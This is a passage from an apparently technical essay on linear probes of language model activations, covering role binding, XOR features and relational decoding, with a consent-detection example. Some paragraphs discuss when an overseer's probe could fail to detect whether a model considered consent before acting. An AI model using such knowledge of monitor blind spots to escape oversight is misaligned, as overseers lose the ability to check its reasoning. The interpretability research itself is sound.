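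*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a linear probe can read both an input and the exclusive or (XOR) of that input with another. Reading the XOR takes larger weights, up to about 13 instead of 4. Probe training often penalises large weights, so when two features both fit the examples, it may favour the simpler one. If Ana owns every room in the training passages, the probe could learn "Ana consents" even though the network also represents "the owner consents".

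The limit therefore comes from the network's state at the point where the probe reads it, not from the concept of valid consent. Claim 2 is not true of all relational concepts, but it holds for matching conditions wherever the owner's and consenter's contributions are only added together.

### Storing a feature and being able to read it

A network may represent a concept linearly even if a linear probe cannot easily read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, distinguishes these two properties, which researchers often treat as equivalent.

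Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here z_i is the value of feature i in the passage, and a_i is the vector that represents the feature. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i for which b_i·h is close to z_i. The difficulty is interference, because the probe's score is:

b_i·h = z₁(b_i·a₁) + z₂(b_i·a₂) + … + z_m(b_i·a_m)

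Ideally, b_i·a_i is 1 and all the other inner products are 0. But a network may store far more features than the activation has numbers, and then some of those other inner products must be nonzero. Suppose a probe for "Ana consents" also responds by 0.1 to each of five other features in a passage. Even if Ana does not consent, the probe outputs 0.5, halfway between absent and present.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng asked how many dimensions a network needs to store m features if at most k of them are active at once. The table leaves out constant factors.

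| How the features are read | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By any method | k log(m/k) | |
| By linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The first row is an older result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements. In both rows the total number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Doubling k, the number of features active at once, roughly doubles the dimensions that are enough for an unrestricted method but roughly quadruples those that linear probes need.

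The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. If each of k active features interferes by less than ε/k, the total error is less than ε. The lower bound uses the rank of the matrix of products b_i·a_j. In d dimensions, this rank is at most d, but a matrix with ones on its diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. With too few dimensions, some probe must therefore respond noticeably to at least k other features, all pushing its score in the same direction. The same lower bound applies if the probe only has to detect whether a feature is present, and it still holds if the probe adds a constant or applies an increasing activation function.

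These bounds still allow a linear probe to read a matching condition such as "the consenter is the owner" if the network has computed it as one of the m features. If the network has stored only separate features for each person, such as "Ana is the owner" and "Ana is the consenter", the match is not one of the features in the sum. The bounds suggest that linear probes may have more trouble with passages that involve many people and relations, because more features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng leave open how much two-layer probes would help and when linear probes can read features that a network stores nonlinearly.

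They also show that the vector that represents a feature can be almost at right angles to the vector that detects it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different kinds of object. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10, a change of (1, 1) in the activation becomes (10, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) have to become (0.1, 1) to give the same score. A probe's weights therefore need not be the right direction to add when steering the model.

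Yao and colleagues also show that where in the model a probe reads affects which claims make sense. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys. Stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it to compensate changes the angles between queries but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so these angles depend on how the model is written down, not on what it computes. Whether some linear probe can separate two groups of activations is more robust, because no invertible linear change of coordinates affects it.

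### Fitting random labels

Linear probes can also be too powerful. With few examples and many dimensions, a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the network represents. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling p points a linear classifier can reproduce:

C(p, N) = 2 × [number of ways to choose 0, 1, …, or N − 1 items from p − 1]

For a probe with d weights and a threshold, N is d + 1. The formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three points on one line in a plane. The four combinations of owner and consenter, drawn as the corners of a square, give p = 4 and N = 3. A linear probe can therefore reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 ways to label the four points. The two it cannot reproduce are the matching condition and its opposite.

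A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 numbers can reproduce every possible labelling of up to 4,097 examples, including labels chosen by tossing a coin. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a New York University note, gives an approximation by which the probe could fit about 98 percent of all labellings of 8,000 examples but only about 1 percent of those of 8,400.

This does not contradict the result on matching. In a tensor product with separate roles, the four cases are always the corners of a parallelogram, so they lie in one plane however many dimensions the activation has. Real activations would probably deviate slightly from this pattern. In thousands of dimensions, a probe might use these accidental deviations to fit all its training examples, then fail on a new example in which Chloe owns the room.

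Researchers sometimes use Cover's theorem to check whether a probe could have memorised its data. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) trained a probe with 53,781 parameters to recognise questions labelled "must halt", with only 48 examples of them. The final layer was a linear classifier in ten dimensions, which could fit every possible labelling of at most 11 points. This bound doesn't cover the earlier layer, and the classifier could still fit some labellings of 48 points. The researchers therefore left out each "must halt" question in turn and trained the probe on the rest. It recognised 29 of the 48 omitted questions (60 percent).

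Testing a probe on new examples often exposes memorisation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes fitted their training data well, but only 165 of those also passed the threshold on test data. These probes were small two-layer neural networks, so the proportion may differ for linear probes.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples does not reveal every kind of memorisation, because the same words or people may appear in both the training and the test data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task, whose labels are random but consistent. For part-of-speech tagging, for example, the control task might label every "dog" as a verb and every "run" as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which label goes with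 which word. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more complex probe was almost no better at the real task but much better at memorising random labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, so its 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task alone is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

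Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to contain the most information. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the part of speech.

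They do not conclude that researchers should use only simple probes. On the task of finding which word another word depends on grammatically, networks with hidden layers were more accurate than a bilinear probe, which multiplies values from two activations together. Simpler probes may therefore be unable to read some of the information about sentence structure. But a network with one hidden layer was 92.3 percent accurate on the real task and 93.0 percent accurate on random labels, so its success is hard to interpret.

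*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The random label depends only on the word, which the activation usually identifies, so the activation contributes too. The paper's own method, which probes a model through prompts, would rank as the least selective of three on control tasks, although another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite. Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends selectivity as a way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *Refit the Probe* used a similar control for its parity results, and its probes trained on shuffled labels were right almost exactly half the time.

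A consent probe could pass a control task without capturing binding. A probe that detects any mention of consent is responding to a real feature of the text, so it may do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. To detect this failure, researchers would need to test all four combinations of owner and consenter, using people who did not appear in training.

A probe can also read information that the network copied from its input. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) tested a transformer designed for databases with several linked tables. Even before the network was trained, linear probes could identify almost perfectly which table a cell came from and which other table it was linked to. Training the network improved their accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. The residual stream carries input information through the layers, so a probe may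 find it even if the network has learned nothing about how to use it.

The paper suggests probing for something that a cell does not contain and that the network has to work out from other tables, such as a property of the values in a linked row. A similar test for consent could use a passage that names the owner in one sentence and the consenter in another, so that information about either person alone would not be enough to tell whether the consent was valid.

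## Probing experiments on roles and combinations of features

We can work out algebraically what a linear probe detects only if we know how a network stores roles. Nobody knows this in advance for a trained language model, so researchers have to test it. The most informative tests keep the words fixed and change only who did what to whom, because a representation that records concepts without their roles would then be the same in every case.

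### Sentences with swapped roles

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 short sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and four altered versions of each.

| What changes | Example | Same roles? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words | The attorney rescued the writer | Yes |
| Only the grammar | The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes |
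| Only the roles | The author saved the lawyer | No |
| Words, grammar and roles | The attorney was rescued by the writer | No |

They ran the sentences through four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They then used cosine similarity to compare each version's activation with that of the original sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 if two activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

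In all four models, "the author saved the lawyer", which swaps the roles in the original sentence, was closer to the original than "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps them. About 120 people who rated the sentences for similarity showed the opposite pattern. On average, they rated the role-swapped sentence about as far from the original as the version that changed everything.

The models' activations could still contain the roles, because cosine similarity depends on everything in an activation. Suppose that an activation had just two numbers, one for grammar and one for roles:

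- original: (3, 1)
- passive with the same roles: (−3, 1)
- active with swapped roles: (3, −1)

The original sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the role-swapped sentence and −0.8 with the passive. Similarity therefore reflects grammatical form, but a linear probe with weights (0, 1) still identifies the roles perfectly.

Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to look for role information in any part of the activation. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 grammatical structures, such as "it was the milk that the man gave the woman". Each structure appeared with both assignments of giver and receiver. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' activations, whether the roles were the same in both. They used ten of the structures for training and the other two for testing.

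Many accuracies were reliably above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but most were below 60 percent. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged a little over 60 percent. Its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which structures the researchers held out, so the probe had not learned a general code for roles.

However, this task is itself a matching condition, which makes it hard for a linear classifier. Suppose that a probe could read the giver perfectly from each sentence, scoring 1 for the man and −1 for the woman. Subtracting one sentence's score from another's gives 0 if the giver is the same and 2 or −2 if not, so the matching pairs fall between the two kinds of mismatch. Any two structures produce four pairs. If the researcher always subtracts the second structure from the first, no linear classifier can get more than three of the four right, whatever the activations contain.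 (Some of the reported results exceed 75 percent, so the order of subtraction probably carried information about the roles in those cases.) Low accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that the roles are missing from the activations.

Denning and colleagues found much clearer role information in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each word's activation draws on the other words. They tested this only in BERT, because the heads in the other three models connect a word only to itself and earlier words. For each of BERT's 144 heads, a classifier received ten attention weights per sentence, and the classifier for the best head reached 79 percent. In this head, the verb usually drew more on the giver than on the receiver, regardless of the sentence's grammar.

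The attention classifier had the easier task. The researchers had already picked out the verb and the nouns for it, so each number it received described a connection between two known words. The other classifier had to find the roles in a single activation for the whole sentence. Still, the result shows that BERT computes who did what to whom at some point, even if the information is hard to find in the activation researchers usually treat as the sentence's representation.

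The models were also small or old. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 Small (2019) have little more than 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon (both 2023) have 7 and 8 billion. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in this study, but all of them were much smaller than current models.

### Roles in newer models

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports much better results from newer models. It uses 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will help the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For each model, the researchers learned one vector for each word and one for each role, combined these into a tensor product representation, and applied a linear transformation to predict the activation.

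The table shows how well the predictions fitted new sentences. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average activation. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, for uses such as search.

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
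| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

The fit leaves between a quarter and about a third of the variation in the language models unexplained. This may be because the researchers used the activation at the full stop, which these models use to predict the next word rather than summarise the sentence.

Ordinary linear probes could nevertheless read the roles from all six models. A probe for the subject or object chose among 77 occupations, so guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time. On ModernBERT, trained probes identified the subject 99.3 percent of the time and the object 96.5 percent. Probes calculated from the tensor product fit, without further training, scored 89.6 percent for the subject and 91.5 percent for the object. On EmbeddingGemma, both kinds of probe exceeded 99 percent.

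The researchers also tested whether the fit extended to new combinations. They excluded from the fitting data every sentence with any of seven occupations as its subject or any of seven others as its object. For example, they used the fit to predict the activation for "the musician will help the chef" when the fitting data included musicians only as objects. Across the embedding models, the average R² was 0.95 for sentences with new combinations and 0.97 for other new sentences. If these models stored "musician as subject" and "musician as object" as unrelated concepts, the fit could not have predicted one from the other. This makes it more plausible that a probe for a role could work for people absent from its training data.

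A tensor product code does not guarantee that linear probes will work, though. The same paper includes a small network that learned to reverse lists of six numbers without error. A linear probe identified the first number in the list only 58.7 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the network's activation with the one that the tensor product fit predicted, the network still produced the correct reversed list in more than 99.9 percent of cases. The fit compresses 4,096 products into an activation of 256 numbers, and a linear probe cannot always undo such compression.

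Several differences could explain why these results look so much better than those of Denning and colleagues:

- **The measurement.** Cosine similarity reflects whatever varies most in an activation, while a trained probe can ignore everything except the roles.
- **The question.** Reading the subject of one sentence is easier for a linear classifier than judging whether two sentences match.
- **The sentences.** In "the linguist will help the chef", the subject always comes second and always does the helping. A probe could succeed by reading a word's position, which would not have worked with 12 different structures.
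- **The models.** The newer models are larger or have had better training.

The choice of token, meaning the word or punctuation mark where the researchers read the activation, explains less. Both studies used the full stop for ordinary language models. For BERT, Denning and colleagues used a special marker before the sentence. The fixed template is the biggest weakness of the newer study.

A probe may find a role in a model's activations even if the model does not use it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use roles by editing activations. They fitted tensor products to seven language models and examined GPT-OSS in most detail. In one example, they gave the network the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object.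 The network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit kept every word and changed only which noun "clever" was bound to, so the model's behaviour must depend on how it stores that binding.

### Bindings spread over several words

All these experiments assume that one activation contains the whole relation, but a transformer has an activation for every token and can store parts of a relation in different ones.

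An influential early account of this came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave models short passages that placed Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, then asked which city Bob lives in. They concluded that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of each pair:

- at "Alice": f(Alice) + e₁, and at "France": g(France) + a₁
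- at "Bob": f(Bob) + e₂, and at "Thailand": g(Thailand) + a₂

Here f and g turn names and countries into vectors, and e and a are the tags. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose tag is paired with Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags in a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. They estimated a₂ − a₁ by averaging over many passages, then added it to the activation for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. If the account is right, the model should then connect Alice with Thailand. Accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect, and swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference.

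If a model stores a binding only through tags, a probe that reads one activation cannot recover it. The activation at "France" encodes that France belongs to the first pair, but not who else is in that pair. A linear probe that reads both activations also fails, because with two pairs it would have to check whether two tags match, which is the same problem as checking whether the owner and the consenter are the same person. The model can make this comparison because attention multiplies vectors from different positions.

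Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but also found a question-answering task in which the model used a more direct method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) complicates the account further by summarising evidence that models gather information about a whole group at its last member. In "Ann loves pie", only the activation at "pie" can contain information about both Ann and pie, because each activation depends only on the words up to that point. A probe might therefore find the binding at one word and miss it at another.

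Gur-Arieh and colleagues also studied how models retrieve a binding. Suppose that one passage pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. Another passage pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second passage into the first. The answer showed what the activation contained:

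- "Jam" means that it pointed to the second pair in the list.
- "Ale" means that it pointed to whatever goes with Ann.
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the answer.

The model used all three methods. In a list of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. There, the model relied more on the other two methods, and many of its other answers came from groups near the right position. Nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters showed similar mixtures of methods. A probe trained to detect "second pair" in short passages could therefore become unreliable in long ones, even if the model still answers correctly by another method.

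### Relations that a model works out only when asked

A model may also leave a relation unresolved until it needs the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with passages about seven boxes. Each passage describes the contents of the boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

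The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe on the activation at the final "the". The first two rows of the table count only objects that the passage mentions, because otherwise a probe could score well by always answering "absent". The results come from CodeLlama-13B.

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, contains a given object | Below 30% | About 12% |
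| Whether the object is in the box in the question | Nearly 90% | About 50% |
| Whether the passage mentions the object at all | High | |

The activation contained the objects as a bag of concepts and the answer to the current question, but the probes could not recover the contents of all seven boxes. The probes did worse at the full stop before the question. The researchers also could not find an updated record of the affected boxes at the individual instructions.

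Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question specifies a box, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. In the Othello network, by contrast, linear probes could read the board. They suggest that ordinary language models have less need to keep a record when the text names every object and the models can look back at it. Their probes were linear, so the result does not rule out a record that linear probes would miss.

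The model also tracks the removal of objects less relationally than the task requires. The instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" seems to create a tag that makes the model less likely to say "jar" whichever box the question is about. The researchers predicted new kinds of mistakes from this finding, then confirmed that the model makes them. A model with a similar shortcut for consent could treat Ana as having withdrawn permission from Dev when she had withdrawn it only from Ben.

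These results matter for where to put a consent probe. Suppose that a long passage says Ana owns the room, describes other events, and then says Ben agreed to his own entry. By the last full stop, the model may have stored both facts without comparing the owner with the person who consented. A probe at that point could fail because of its timing rather than the form of the concept, even if the model would correctly answer "no" when asked whether Ben had permission.

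An overseer could add the question "Did Ben have valid permission?" and read the activation at the end of it. The probe would then be more likely to find an answer, but that answer would show what the model can work out when asked, not whether it had considered Ben's permission before it acted. If the model never made the comparison, the original activations contain no answer for any probe to find.

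### Combinations of unrelated features

Other experiments suggest that models sometimes compute combinations of features that they have no obvious use for. This matters for consent because a matching condition is a version of exclusive or (XOR). A linear probe cannot exceed 75 percent accuracy on a balanced XOR test unless the network has already combined the two features.

In 2024, an interpretability researcher tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, expecting the model not to represent such combinations. The researcher took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe was then trained to detect statements that began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A model has no apparent reason to compute this, but the probe was almost perfectly accurate on test statements. Other pairs of features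 gave similar results, such as whether a text contained "true" or "false" combined with whether it ended in "banana" or "shed".

A large activation might make such combinations readable by chance. To check, the researcher shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model learned but keeps its size and general statistics. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not" separately, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75 percent accuracy. Training therefore seems to have made the combination readable.

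Attempts to repeat the finding gave weaker results. Another researcher used a different model and 100,000 product reviews, each preceded by "Alice" or "Bob". Probes were more than 90 percent accurate for the name and for whether the review was positive, but only 75 percent accurate for the XOR of the two, which they could have achieved even if the model had no feature for it. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, a probe beat 75 percent only in the last layer and at one point in training. The original data set had only 3,000 statements, and its training and test statements were not fully independent. The finding may hold for some models and features but not others.

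One possible explanation is interference. If the same attention heads carry information about the name and about the word "not", each may change slightly when the other is present. A probe can use this difference if it is consistent. The model may also compute a related combination for a good reason. Let a be 1 if Ana owns the room and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if Ana consents and 0 otherwise. If only Ana and Ben could fill either role, then:

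match = 1 − a − b + 2(a AND b)

This equals 1 when the owner and the consenter are the same person and 0 otherwise. If a model has directions for a, b, and "Ana owns the room and consents", a linear probe can therefore detect whether the owner and the consenter are the same person when the candidates are these two people. The model would need other directions for a probe to do the same for Chloe and Dev.

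Models cannot make every combination of features readable by linear probes. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, but more than 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a network needs roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read the XOR of every subset of n features. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features. Reading only the pairs takes far fewer dimensions, and a basic matching condition involves only one pair.

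A probe can also fail when the combination it needs is readable. As in the earlier proof, let x be 1 if Ana owns the room and −1 if Ben does, and let y be 1 if Ana consents and −1 if Ben does, so that xy is 1 when the consent is valid. Suppose that the activation contains both y and xy, but Ana owns the room in every training passage. Then y and xy are equal throughout training, so the examples can't distinguish them. If both vary equally strongly in the activation, the probe may learn the score y + xy. When Ben owns the room, xy equals −y, so the score is always zero and can't separate valid from invalid consent.

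In the LLaMA experiment, the basic features varied more strongly than their XOR, which should help a probe for a basic feature. If y varies twice as strongly as xy, a simple probe might learn the score 4y + xy, which is 5y when Ana owns the room and 3y when Ben does. The score would still correctly indicate whether Ana consents. But as a test of valid consent, it would be wrong every time Ben owned the room, because it would classify Ana's consent as valid and Ben's as invalid.

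In practice, some probes transfer better than others. In the same experiment, a probe trained to separate true from false statements beginning with "Alice" also worked on those beginning with "Bob", but a probe trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to statements with it. For consent, varying the owner as well as the consenter in the training passages would separate y from xy, but the same problem could arise with any other feature that stays constant in those passages, such as whether the property is a room or a bicycle.

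## Measurements of how models encode relations

The experiments on swapped roles tested whether an activation encodes who did what to whom in a particular passage. Models also encode relations that hold outside any one passage, such as which instrument a musician plays or which city is a country's capital. Studies of how models store these relations have mostly used facts about well-known people and places, not norms.

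### A relation as a linear map

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it has to get from an activation for Miles Davis to one that produces the word "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that one formula can approximate this step for every musician:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation at the last token of the subject's name, at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the next word. The matrix W and the offset b stay the same for every subject. This formula is a linear relational embedding, an idea that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton introduced around 2000. To find W and b, the researchers did the following:

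1. They gave the model a prompt for the relation, preceded by other examples of it, and recorded s and o.
2. They calculated how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix.
3. They repeated this for eight subjects. W is the average matrix, and b is the average of o − Ws.
4. They multiplied W by a constant, because the average underestimates how much o changes.

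They then applied the formula to new subjects and measured how often it gave the same next word as the full model, which they call faithfulness. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, faithfulness was above 60 percent for almost half of the 47 relations. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies.

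How well the formula worked also depended on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers may discard facts about the subject to prepare to predict the next word.

A linear map of this kind amounts to a set of linear probes. Let d be the weights with which the model scores the word "trumpet". Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score is:

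d·(Ws + b) = (Wᵀd)·s + d·b

This is a linear probe on s with weights Wᵀd. It detects PLAYS(x, trumpet), a relation with one place already filled. "Plays the trumpet" is a one-place predicate of the kind Gentner described, and a model can store it as an attribute of Miles Davis. The success of these maps shows that linear probes can detect some relations once one place is fixed, but not that they can determine whether two arbitrary people stand in a given relation.

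The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and asked it to complete the sentence a third time. The model's top answer was correct only 2 percent of the time. Applying the map to the subject's activation gave the correct answer 54 percent of the time.

### From maps to concept directions

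Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran the map backwards to find directions for concepts such as being located in France. For each example of a city in France, they calculated:

v = W†(o − b)

W† is an approximate inverse of W. It keeps only the directions that W transmits most strongly, because an exact inverse would magnify noise in the others. The researchers averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1 to get the concept's direction. They classified a city by taking the inner product of its activation with each country's direction and choosing the country with the highest value.

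On Llama 2 7B, this method was 81 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for a standard linear classifier trained on the same kind of activations. The method's directions were also better for steering. Subtracting "located in England" from the activations for London and adding "located in France" should make the model favour France over England. Edits like this succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent with the standard classifier's directions. Both methods use weighted sums, so a linear probe's poor result may come from how researchers chose its weights.

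Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations, such as which city is the capital of which country. Only Paris is the capital of France, so no other example could test a direction for "capital of France". Their directions therefore represent properties that several subjects share.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the original maps by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps worked well for relations they were not made for. The maps from a capital city to its country and from a food to its country extracted the same property, which the researchers call "country-of-X". Other overlaps had little to do with meaning. A map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many adjectives and their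 superlatives begin with the same token.

The maps also had so much in common that a shared formula with under a million parameters could outperform 47 separate matrices with about 788 million in total. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties instead of distinct relations. A map for "the person who consented" might similarly extract anyone connected with the permission, including the person who received it.

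### Which relations are linear

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that how well a linear map captures a relation depends a lot on the relation's subject. In OLMo-3-7B, linear maps reproduced the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5 percent for a person's father. Hernandez and colleagues had suspected a different cause, that a relation is hard to encode linearly if it has a huge range of possible answers, such as people's names.

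The researchers tried to predict such differences without using the relation. They estimated what the model was likely to output about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for", then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the relational question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. How often the subject and object appeared together in OLMo's training text was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.46.

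This is probably because Paris is prominent among the model's associations with France, while a person's father is rarely so prominent. If so, these results may be weak evidence about consent in a new passage. The model has no stored association between Ana and her room, so it must infer the relation from the text.

Faithfulness can also overstate what a map recovers. When prompted for the university a person attended, OLMo predicted "University" as the next token for 54 of 91 people. A map could match the model on all 54 without identifying any of the universities.

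Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each part of the formula contributes, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its subject term, Ws, with the one from the map for largest cities, but the offset alone gave none. This suggests that the offset mainly selects the relation and the subject term supplies the country. But for relations between forms of a word, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix alone worked nearly as well as the matrix and offset together.

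More data can also reveal linear structure that a small sample misses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used many more examples per relation and trained probes to predict the vector the model uses to represent the answer as an output word. Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding of these vectors, but the new probes often ranked the right answer near the top of the whole vocabulary. They scored 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, where a probe that always ranked the right answer first would score 1 and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

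Models also make up answers more often about relations that a linear map fits well. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented people, places and companies. The models should have declined to answer, but one said that the invented Tedoso Hall is in the "United States". Across 15 relations, the correlations between linear fit and the rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

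A possible explanation is that a linear map produces a plausible output for any subject, including one the model has no information about. Lu and colleagues did not test this by intervening on the models. They also found that models answered more accurately about real subjects when the relation was more linear, so linearity may improve answers when the model has stored the fact but lead to false ones when it has not. A readout for the owner of a room could likewise return a plausible owner even if the passage never names one.

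### Comparing two activations

A linear map takes one activation and returns another. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two such maps with a bilinear probe, which takes two activations and scores how well they fit a relation.

| Probe | Formula | How it represents a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | o ≈ Ws + b | A matrix and an offset lead from subject to object |
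| Translational | o ≈ s + v | The same offset leads from every subject to its object |
| Bilinear | score = sᵀMo | A matrix scores each pair of subject and object |

Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on statements about 1,000 invented families, using eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was. A model could work out these facts from the others. For example, if Tom is the son of a man named Jack, then Jack is Tom's father. Some models did this almost perfectly. Others learned every training fact but failed on the missing ones, a problem known as the reversal curse.

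In a model that succeeded, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95 percent, between layers 6 and 9 of 12. The linear and translational probes stayed near or below the one-third accuracy expected from guessing within the right family. In a model with the reversal curse, all three probes did poorly.

A bilinear representation makes reversal easy because:

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

If the matrix M represents "husband", its transpose Mᵀ represents "wife". Kim and colleagues confirmed that the transposed matrices identified the reverse relations, and found that multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" identified fathers. When they edited models to give a woman a different husband, those with a strong bilinear structure usually also updated the related facts about his wife and children. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in how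 well edits spread.

Obligations have the same two-way form. In Hohfeld's analysis, Ana's claim against Ben and Ben's duty to Ana are the same relation, so a bilinear model could represent the claim with a matrix M and the duty with its transpose Mᵀ. A model with the reversal curse might store the claim but fail to produce the duty.

In the bilinear formula, if o always stands for the same man, Mo is a fixed list of weights, and a linear probe with those weights can detect his wife. But detecting married couples in general requires multiplying two activations. The matching condition on consent is a special case in which M leaves vectors unchanged, so the score is the inner product of the owner's and consenter's vectors.

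The comparison between probes was uneven because the researchers fitted the bilinear probe to data on 1,250 people but estimated the linear map from ten examples per relation. They chose ten after also trying 100 and 500. They also used small models trained only on artificial text, so large models trained on ordinary text may store relations differently.

### Hierarchies in different domains

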